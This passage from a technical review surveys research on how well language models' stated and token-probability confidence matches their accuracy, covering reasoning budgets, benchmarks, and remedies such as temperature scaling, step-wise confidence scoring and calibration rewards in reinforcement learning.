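GLM-4's improvement is smaller than it looks, because its ECE of 0.150 comes from a two-turn prompt. With the single-turn prompt, its ECE was already 0.084. On NonambigQA, however, the examples lowered GLM-4's ECE to 0.126, well below its single-turn result of 0.246 and GLM-Z1's 0.209.

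In the abstract of the conference version, Yoon and colleagues describe this experiment as "fully isolating slow thinking" as the source of the gains. Isolating it would require a control with three examples of short, direct reasoning, because any worked examples might improve how a model uses the confidence scale. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary model can judge its answers better than it does when given only a plain step-by-step instruction.

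### Questions with several correct answers

A model can also be overconfident because it stops searching too early. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with MuSoBench, a set of problems that each require finding every valid solution. One task is to find all conflict-free timetables for a few courses, and the other is to find all subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target.

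For example, the numbers 18, 25, 16, 45, 48, 40, 38, 14, 22 and 8 have five subsets that add up to 62, including 14 + 48 and 22 + 40. A model that lists only those two has found 40% of the solutions, a share known as recall. Guan and colleagues calculate ECE from recall instead of accuracy, so if the model states 95% confidence, they count a gap of 55 points.

The study compared three pairs of ordinary and reasoning settings: Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. The ordinary models received the instruction "Think step by step before answering," so both groups reasoned before answering, as in the study by Yoon and colleagues. Only the Qwen pair uses the same model in both settings.

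With short reasoning, ECE was above 0.78 for all three model families. Long reasoning lowered it by at least 18%. The OpenAI model's ECE fell below 0.10, but the open models' ECE stayed above 0.56. As problems became harder, the reasoning models' confidence fell, while the ordinary models' confidence stayed high even though they found a smaller share of the solutions.

Long reasoning did not make Qwen3-8B reliable. In thinking mode, it found only 10% of the timetables on average and had an expected calibration error of 0.77. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 87%.

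Part of this gap may come from the prompt's wording. The researchers asked for a rating of "confidence in the proposed answer", which could mean the correctness of the listed solutions rather than the completeness of the list. On the subset task, Qwen3-8B's implied average confidence was about 90%, and 86% of the subsets it listed were correct, so its confidence was nearly right under that reading. On timetables, only 55% of its listed solutions were correct, so it was overconfident under either reading.

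Guan and colleagues suggest that short reasoning narrows too soon to a few lines of thought, which they call cognitive rigidity. When they told the models to recheck their lists, the ordinary models found at most another 0.3% of the correct solutions. The reasoning models found more, up to about 3%. Attention in Qwen3-8B's middle layers was spread more widely with long reasoning than with short. This is consistent with a broader search but does not show that narrow attention causes overconfidence.

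Pooling the solutions from 32 separate chains helped much more. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, it raised the share of timetables found from 10% to 50% and the share of subsets found from 21% to 51%. A single long chain evidently explores far less than many separate chains do. ECE improved less, from 0.77 to 0.64 on timetables and from 0.68 to 0.65 on subsets. The pooled confidence must have been too low on some problems, because the share found plus ECE exceeds 100%.

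### Training that can make confidence worse

Training a model to reason does not improve the calibration of every kind of confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* studies models trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and measures their confidence as the probability of the token that gives the decision. This training improved performance but made the models extremely overconfident. Fine-tuning on example answers improved performance less but gave much better calibration.

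The paper's explanation is that the decision token, like the letter D in the tank question, only repeats a decision already reached in the reasoning. The finding does not contradict Yoon and colleagues' results, because they measured stated confidence, which can differ from token probabilities.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that reasoning models answered "I don't know" to factual questions significantly less often than ordinary models did. The paper describes this as a drawback of reasoning training in small models, which became less able to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Consistent with this effect of size, Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models in stated confidence grew as the models got larger.

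The two studies also measured different behaviour. Yoon and colleagues required an answer to every question, and a model can state lower confidence in its doubtful answers yet rarely decline to answer. R1-Distill-Qwen, which rarely stated confidence below 55%, fits this description. Switching to a reasoning model could therefore worsen an application that relies on the model to abstain, even if it improves one that uses the stated confidence.

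### Frontier models in 2026

The models in these studies are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The technical reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contain no measure of calibration for newer ones, but one widely used benchmark does record stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult questions in dozens of subjects, from advanced mathematics to the humanities. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that each model gives an answer and a confidence, from which the company calculates a root-mean-square calibration error:

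$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so on the same bins this error is never smaller than ECE. A model's average confidence can therefore be at most its accuracy plus its RMS error. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026, including these:

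| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (points) | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

Even the best-calibrated of these models had a calibration error of 46 points, so strong reasoning models can still be badly overconfident on questions they find hard. Newer models have passed these accuracy scores. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%.

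Much of the difference in calibration error between these models may come from accuracy. Gemini's error was 33 points lower than that of Llama 4 Maverick, an ordinary model, but Gemini was also 40 points more accurate. Accuracy is not the only factor, since two models with accuracies of 20.3% and 21.6% on Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard had calibration errors of 34 and 72.

The way the organizers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. They considered a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. On a set made up only of the 20% it got wrong, it would score zero while still giving 80% confidence. The effect should be weaker for later models, which were not used to select the questions.

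Errors in the answer key add to the problem because they cause correct answers to be marked wrong. The encyclopedia article cites an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding.

These results cannot be compared with results from the same models with reasoning switched off. The February table lists Claude Opus 4.6 only in its thinking setting. According to BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark*, the standard prompt made every model, including ordinary ones such as GPT-4o, write out step-by-step reasoning before its answer. Measuring how reasoning affects a frontier model's confidence would require comparing its confidence in the same answers with reasoning on and off.

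## Longer reasoning budgets

A reasoning budget controls how long a model reasons before it answers. It may be an effort level, such as "low" or "high", or a maximum number of thinking tokens. In several experiments, larger budgets raised models' confidence, and calibration improved only when accuracy rose by more than confidence did.

### Effort and accuracy in reasoning models

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Each model answered questions from five datasets and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The datasets were ARC-Challenge (school science), five subjects from MMLU, StrategyQA, GPQA, and SimpleQA (short factual questions, each of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once).

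The models were generally overconfident, and most of their confidence values on the three harder datasets were above 85%. All four models answered more than 90% of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge and MMLU but fewer than 40% on SimpleQA, so their calibration looked much better on the first two datasets than on SimpleQA. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was almost exactly −1 for Gemini, as it would be for a model with constant confidence. It was −0.69 for Claude, whose confidence followed question difficulty more closely. Each correlation is based on only five averages.

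Mei and colleagues could vary the reasoning effort of only two models, Claude and o3-mini. They used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings for o3-mini, gave Claude roughly equivalent numbers of thinking tokens, and averaged the two models' results. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose much more.

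For a model that is overconfident throughout, the change in ECE is

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

If confidence had stayed constant, ECE on GPQA would have fallen by 10.8 points, as much as accuracy rose. It fell by only 5.5, so average confidence must have risen by about 5.3 points. On SimpleQA, confidence must have risen by more than twice as much as accuracy. Higher effort made the models more confident on both datasets, but accuracy rose more than confidence only on GPQA.

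The paper's summary, that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, is too broad. Average ECE across the datasets fell as effort rose. But high-confidence answers became more common, and answers with 90% to 95% confidence became less accurate. At higher effort, the models also failed more often to give their answers in the required format, especially on GPQA, so the results at each effort level may not cover exactly the same questions.

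### Questions that stay wrong

To separate confidence from accuracy, Mei and colleagues selected the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence in the wrong answers rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Mei and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning reinforces the mistake, and they compare this with a psychological finding that people who have more time to think become more confident even when they keep the same answer.

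With more reasoning effort, a model can become more confident on questions it still gets wrong without becoming less well calibrated. Suppose it solves 60 of 100 similar questions at low effort, with 60% confidence in each answer, and 80 at high effort, with 80% confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated both times. If it got the 20 questions it misses at high effort wrong at low effort too, its confidence on those questions rose from 60% to 80%.

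This defence could apply to GPQA, where accuracy rose substantially, but hardly to SimpleQA. The paper reports no AUROC, so it does not show whether confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Step-by-step wording and a second look

The study directly tested the zero-shot instruction on reasoning models by comparing four prompts. The basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, and the chain-of-thought prompt put "Analyze step by step" before the same request. A third asked for a confidence at each step, and a fourth asked for five guesses. On average, the chain-of-thought prompt did no better than the basic prompt in accuracy or calibration. Mei and colleagues argue that the instruction adds nothing because these models reason by default. Asking for five guesses made Claude both less accurate and worse calibrated.

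Two details weaken the comparison. The printed SimpleQA prompt limits the response to an answer and a number, so any additional reasoning had to take place in the model's thinking. The paper labels this prompt as the basic one, but it also contains the words "Analyze step by step". This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if the experiment used the same text, the two prompts did not differ on SimpleQA.

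Mei and colleagues also tested whether a fresh session of the same model could correct the confidence in an answer by reading the reasoning behind it. They call this method introspection. The second session could change the confidence but not the answer. In the paper's example, a model dated an art commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The second session's output described the reasoning as relying on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%.

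The researchers compared three versions of the second prompt on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. A neutral version, which asked the model only to think about the reasoning and state a confidence, slightly raised average ECE. Asking it to identify flaws lowered average ECE, whether or not it could see the original confidence. The only exception among the datasets was StrategyQA, where ECE rose slightly when the original confidence was hidden.

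Looking for flaws improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but introspection made Claude more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence. Claude had less to gain because it had been the best calibrated of the models, but that does not explain why its confidence rose.

Higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement for o3-mini and DeepSeek, because their answers stayed the same. However, asking a model to find flaws may lower its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. That would reduce an overconfident model's ECE without making its confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong.

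### Predicting the confidence of experts

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but they measured a different kind of confidence. They gave models statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, with the confidence labels hidden, and asked them to predict whether experts had rated their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high.

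In this study, "overconfidence" means that the predicted labels were higher on average than the experts' labels. It does not measure how sure the model was of its predictions. For example, a model could be quite sure that the experts had chosen "low confidence".

The researchers varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On 300 climate statements, accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, reached 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 6 points, so the early gain could easily be chance. On a second set, which covered the strength of the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason.

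The predicted labels also moved further above the experts' labels. The excess grew from 6% to 21.3% on the climate statements as the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, and from 15.6% to 35.6% on the cancer data by 320 tokens. These increases occurred over less than 2% of the range of budgets, so they mainly show the effect of a little reasoning compared with none. They only weakly support the paper's conclusion that overconfidence keeps getting worse with longer thinking.

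Web search helped far more than reasoning, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than the length of the reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online, with each label printed directly after its statement, so the model may often have found the label itself and not just evidence for it.

### The lock-in hypothesis

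*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* theorizes that later text keeps supporting the model's first hypothesis, an effect it calls lock-in, and applies this theory to reasoning budgets. A short chain may correct careless mistakes, but past some critical budget, confidence grows while accuracy levels off. ECE should therefore fall at first and then rise as the budget increases.

The experiment used 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, received one of four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. These budgets are different zero-shot prompts, so the experiment is more relevant to chain-of-thought prompting than to the effort settings of reasoning models. In the table, average confidence is the published accuracy plus the published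 gap.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Structured steps | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The published ECEs cannot be right, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. With the fullest reasoning, the ECE must have been at least 0.245, but the published value is 0.015. Even if the published ECEs were right, they rise and then fall, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

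The gap between confidence and accuracy roughly halved from direct answering to the fullest reasoning, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 3. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern in Xiong and colleagues' tests, becoming more accurate while its confidence stayed nearly constant. The 8-point drop in accuracy with structured steps might suggest lock-in, but it could be chance, since each instruction had only 40 to 50 usable responses. The most direct evidence of lock-in is the question about A, B and C, which the model answered wrongly with full confidence both without reasoning and with brief reasoning.

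Only 574 of the 1,368 calls produced a usable answer and confidence. The missing responses may more often be uncertain ones that hedged without giving a number, which would make the remaining responses look overconfident. The larger model in the study, Llama-3.3-70B, ran only without reasoning, so its results don't show the effect of longer reasoning. Lock-in remains a plausible hypothesis, but this experiment provides little evidence for it.

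### Effort levels in newer models

More recent comparisons have found small or inconsistent effects. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 three times at each of three effort levels on their 200 unpublished questions.

| GPT-5 effort | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |

The Brier score improved by 0.024 from low to standard effort. Higher accuracy lowered the uncertainty term of the score by only about 0.009, so most of the improvement must come from better calibration or better separation of right and wrong answers. High effort brought no further gain. The low-effort Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 across the three runs, so the improvement from low to standard is uncertain.

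*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Mini on a visual task. Higher effort slightly improved calibration, but going from medium to high made little difference, and both models remained overconfident.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models as graders of students' answers. Changing the reasoning level had little effect on GPT-OSS-120B, whose accuracy varied by at most 1.2 points and ECE by at most 0.009. The thinking and non-thinking versions of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model differed more. On chemistry answers, the thinking version had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.142, compared with 71.7% and 0.197 for the non-thinking version. Accuracy plus ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident, is about 92% for the thinking version and 91% for the non-thinking version, so the thinking version was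 probably no less confident.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models had to give an estimate and an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true value, rather than a confidence in one answer. Most models ran at low, medium and high effort. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level.

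More reasoning effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More effort did improve some models' estimates, including those of GPT-5.2, whose median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a similar test, found that reasoning effort had no consequential effect on the accuracy or calibration of models' estimates.

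Missing answers can distort comparisons between reasoning budgets. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions because it used up its 2,000 tokens before it finished reasoning. The median error of the answers it did give was 5.9%, compared with 24.2% at high effort, when it answered every question. Hobor and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions it answered at low effort, which tended to be easier.

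Comparing different models is an even less reliable way to test how reasoning effort affects calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes from 300 prediction-market questions that extended reasoning hurts calibration, because GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting had an ECE of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the two models differ in training and many other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to effort.

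### Where accuracy stops rising

The increase in ECE on SimpleQA seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that stated confidence became better calibrated as reasoning unfolded, since they also used factual questions on which accuracy barely rose. Different baselines explain part of the discrepancy. Yoon and colleagues started from no reasoning, which puts a reasoning model at a disadvantage, and stopped at the end of its normal chain, whereas Mei and colleagues' low setting already produced a complete chain. The early part of a chain can improve calibration even if a longer chain adds nothing or makes it worse.

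The questions also differed. R1-Distill-Qwen answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while no model in Mei and colleagues' study reached 40% on SimpleQA. If a model has learned the relevant fact, considering rival answers can show how well each one fits, but otherwise a longer search may only produce more reasons for a guess. Yoon and colleagues also found better calibration on NonambigQA, where the same model was right only 49% of the time, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. The models may respond differently to extra reasoning, as o3-mini and Claude did.

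Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions. They prompted most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know", so whether a model answered is a rough measure of its confidence. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

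Most of the new mistakes occurred because the models declined fewer questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of them were on SimpleQA questions that it had declined at lower effort. Two models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, instead made fewer mistakes with more reasoning, mostly because they declined more questions rather than because they found the right answers.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" by inventing supporting details, and the answer was wrong. This looks like the process the lock-in hypothesis describes. Zhao and colleagues also found that the wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. This is weaker evidence of early commitment than it seems, because an answer that appears after the same number of tokens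 is proportionally earlier in a longer chain.

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with an argument from information theory. Some facts, such as a particular person's birthday, cannot be worked out from the question or from general patterns. If A is the correct answer, θ the trained model and â the answer it gives after reasoning, then

$$I(A; \hat{a}) \le I(A; \theta)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning only processes what the model already contains, so without an outside source it cannot supply a missing fact. It can still help the model recall something it has stored, and Zhao and colleagues note that turning thinking on can be beneficial even where further thinking is not. The limit also doesn't force a model to be overconfident, since it could recognize that its search had failed and lower its confidence.

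Mathematics is different, because longer reasoning can produce the answer. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its three-digit answer. As the budget grew, the DeepSeek model solved more problems and became more confident, on average, in its correct answers.

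That does not show that its confidence became more trustworthy, since confidence in wrong answers can rise too. Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary vision-language model, on math problems with pictures. As the reasoning progressed, the probability of the final answer rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

Jurayj and colleagues also let the models answer only when their confidence exceeded a threshold. With a high threshold and a small budget, the models answered few problems but were very accurate on those. With more reasoning they answered more problems, and the accuracy of those answers sometimes fell. A fixed threshold can therefore allow more wrong answers as the budget grows, even while the model solves more problems overall. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, a threshold of 0.95 still gave both models much better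 total scores than answering every problem.

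## Methods for better confidence after reasoning

A developer who wants the accuracy of reasoning without the inflated confidence can change the prompt, rescale the confidence afterwards, or train the model to report its confidence more accurately. Taking a vote across several reasoning chains, asking for several guesses, and checking an answer in a fresh session can all help. Most of the methods below need only one response per question, but some also need labelled questions or further training.

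### Listing facts before reasoning

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that a chain of thought relies too heavily on the first fact it mentions. Their method, described in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, uses four prompts in a row to have the model list the facts it needs, name their sources, reason from them and then answer. For example, when asked what Jamaican people speak, the model lists English and Jamaican Creole before it reasons that there are two languages.

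The main tests used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, on 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and 100 short factual questions. The last column averages the ECEs of two kinds of confidence.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | ECE, token probability | ECE, probability of "True" | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60.3 | 0.255 | 0.351 | 0.303 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 67.2 | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.296 |
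| Self-Ask (follow-up questions) | 60.4 | 0.170 | 0.350 | 0.260 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 64.0 | 0.139 | 0.316 | 0.228 |

The paper reports a 23.5% reduction in ECE but does not name the baseline. It also reports a 13.9% reduction in a second calibration measure, which is exactly the reduction from the direct prompt, so the direct prompt is probably the baseline for both. The ECEs in the table don't quite reproduce the 23.5%. The reduction is about 25% from the direct prompt, 23% from zero-shot chain of thought and only 12% from Self-Ask.

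Fact-and-Reflection was also 3 points less accurate than zero-shot chain of thought, so part of the gain from reasoning was lost. Most of the improvement was in token probability, which the researchers averaged over the whole answer. Some answers included remarks such as "There will need to be further research", which may have lowered the average simply because their wording was hard to predict.

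Fact-and-Reflection scored better than the direct and chain-of-thought prompts on the second measure, which improves only when the gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers widens. This suggests that the method did more than lower every confidence value. The model's remarks were also informative, though the sample was small. It expressed doubt in about 30 answers (8.8%), and only 25% of those were right, compared with 67% of the others.

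It is unclear why the method works. Average ECE rose to 0.284 when the prompt did not ask for sources, even though a model can invent them. On three open models with 13 billion parameters, the full method lowered ECE on StrategyQA by 0.04 to 0.08, but in that test Zhao and colleagues compared it only with the direct prompt.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling leaves the response alone and adjusts its probabilities afterwards. Guo and colleagues recommended it for neural networks in 2017. If $z_k$ is the model's raw score (logit) for option k and $p_k$ is the resulting probability, the adjusted probability is

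$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The second form of the formula needs only the probabilities. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. With T = 2, we take the square root of each probability and divide it by the sum of the square roots. The top option's probability falls to 0.949 / 1.467, or about 0.65, but it is still the highest, so the answer doesn't change.

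The researcher chooses the temperature T on held-out labelled questions, usually by minimizing the log loss. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple search finds the best value. Kumaran and colleagues minimized ECE instead and got T = 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B's choices between two latitudes. That temperature lowers a probability of 0.98 to 0.76.

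The method requires labels and token probabilities but no extra responses. It can fail on easy questions. If the model answers every calibration question correctly, minimizing the log loss pushes T towards zero and makes the model certain of everything. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping T at or above 1.

Direct and reasoning-first answers need separate temperatures, because the method assumes that calibration questions and later questions come from the same distribution. Suppose a model answers questions with two options. Its direct answers all have confidence 0.80 and are right 70% of the time, while its reasoned answers all have confidence 0.98 and are right 75% of the time. The best temperature is about 1.6 for the direct answers and 3.5 for the reasoned ones. Using the direct temperature on reasoned answers would lower their confidence to about 0.92, still 17 points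 too high. Using the reasoning temperature on direct answers would lower their confidence to 0.60, 10 points too low. For the same reason, a developer should fit T again after changing the reasoning budget or the type of question.

Temperature scaling cannot improve discrimination when it rescales a single score, such as the probability of "True", because it keeps the scores in the same order and AUROC depends only on that order. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), higher temperatures lowered the ECE and Brier score of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, but they hardly changed its AUROC and did not correct its wrong answers.

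*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling in general. This is not strictly true with more than two options, because the adjusted probability also depends on how the model divides the rest among the other options. With T = 2, a top probability of 0.60 falls to 0.41 if three other options share the rest equally, while 0.58 falls only to 0.54 if a single option has the rest. This reverses the order of the two answers, but the method does nothing to ensure that such changes improve the ranking.

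Temperature scaling cannot change a stated confidence of 100%. Histogram binning, an older method that Guo and colleagues also tested, can correct it by replacing each confidence value with the accuracy of the calibration answers in the same bin. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence for every reasoned answer on GSM8K, and histogram binning would change this to about 94%. AUROC would still be 0.5 because every answer would still have the same confidence.

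### Combining confidence over successive steps

A single final score ignores how confident the model was along the way. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, record a confidence $c_t$ for each reasoning step t and treat these values as a signal over time. They first smooth the signal, since a sudden jump in confidence after a doubtful step can be misleading. One version limits each value to the lowest earlier value plus a small margin δ:

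$$\tilde{c}_t = \min\Bigl(c_t,\; \min_{i<t} c_i + \delta\Bigr)$$

They then score the smoothed signal with signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a quantity should behave over time. One rule requires confidence to exceed a threshold τ at some point, and the score is the largest margin by which it does:

$$\text{score} = \max\Bigl(0,\; \max_t \tilde{c}_t - \tau\Bigr)$$

If five steps have confidence 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and δ is 0.05, smoothing lowers the last four to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the score is 0.35. Other rules require that confidence never drop sharply, or never change much, between steps.

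The test used Qwen-7B on 432 mathematics questions from Chinese college entrance exams and two reworded versions of each. These are the results when the model evaluated its own confidence:

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence value | 0.692 | 0.677 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.158 | 0.255 |
| Histogram binning | 0.095 | 0.263 |
| Average over steps | 0.542 | 0.498 |
| Threshold rule, with the smoothing above | 0.136 | 0.234 |
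| Threshold rule, with another smoothing method | 0.077 | 0.243 |

The large fall in ECE may provide little information about the steps. The score is a margin above a threshold, and Mao and colleagues tuned the thresholds on labelled questions. Subtracting a well-chosen constant from an overconfident model's scores lowers ECE by itself.

The Brier scores support this doubt. If the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.542 for the average over steps means it was right at most 46% of the time. Assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.25 or lower, so 0.234 is little or no improvement. The paper reports no AUROC. The method adds little computation beyond obtaining a confidence for each step, but histogram binning is simpler and had a similar ECE.

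### Why the reward matters

Rescaling cannot add information that a confidence score lacks, but training can teach a model to use more of what it knows. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q. The expected reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

The reward does not depend on q, the model's stated confidence, so the model receives the same reward whether it states 70% or 100%, and training does not encourage it to report its confidence accurately.

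In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so honest confidence earns the most. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% earns 0.49 on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.40.

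The reward for correctness is still necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence would lose nothing. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log loss causes a similar problem even with the correctness reward, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

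The derivation shows which behaviour receives the most reward, but it does not guarantee that training will produce that behaviour or that confidence will stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

### Results of training with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack facts it needed. They also tested the model on six other datasets and compared RLCR with a separate classifier trained to predict whether an answer was right.

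| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward of 1 or 0, with classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy and improved calibration and discrimination without running a second model. On other tasks, the ECE of 0.21 was still too high for a user to rely on the confidence as given. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

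Part of the gain came from having the model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Leaving out this analysis raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty.

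The effect on accuracy was less consistent in later tests. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models on mathematics. Compared with the ordinary reward, RLCR lowered average accuracy on mathematics by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

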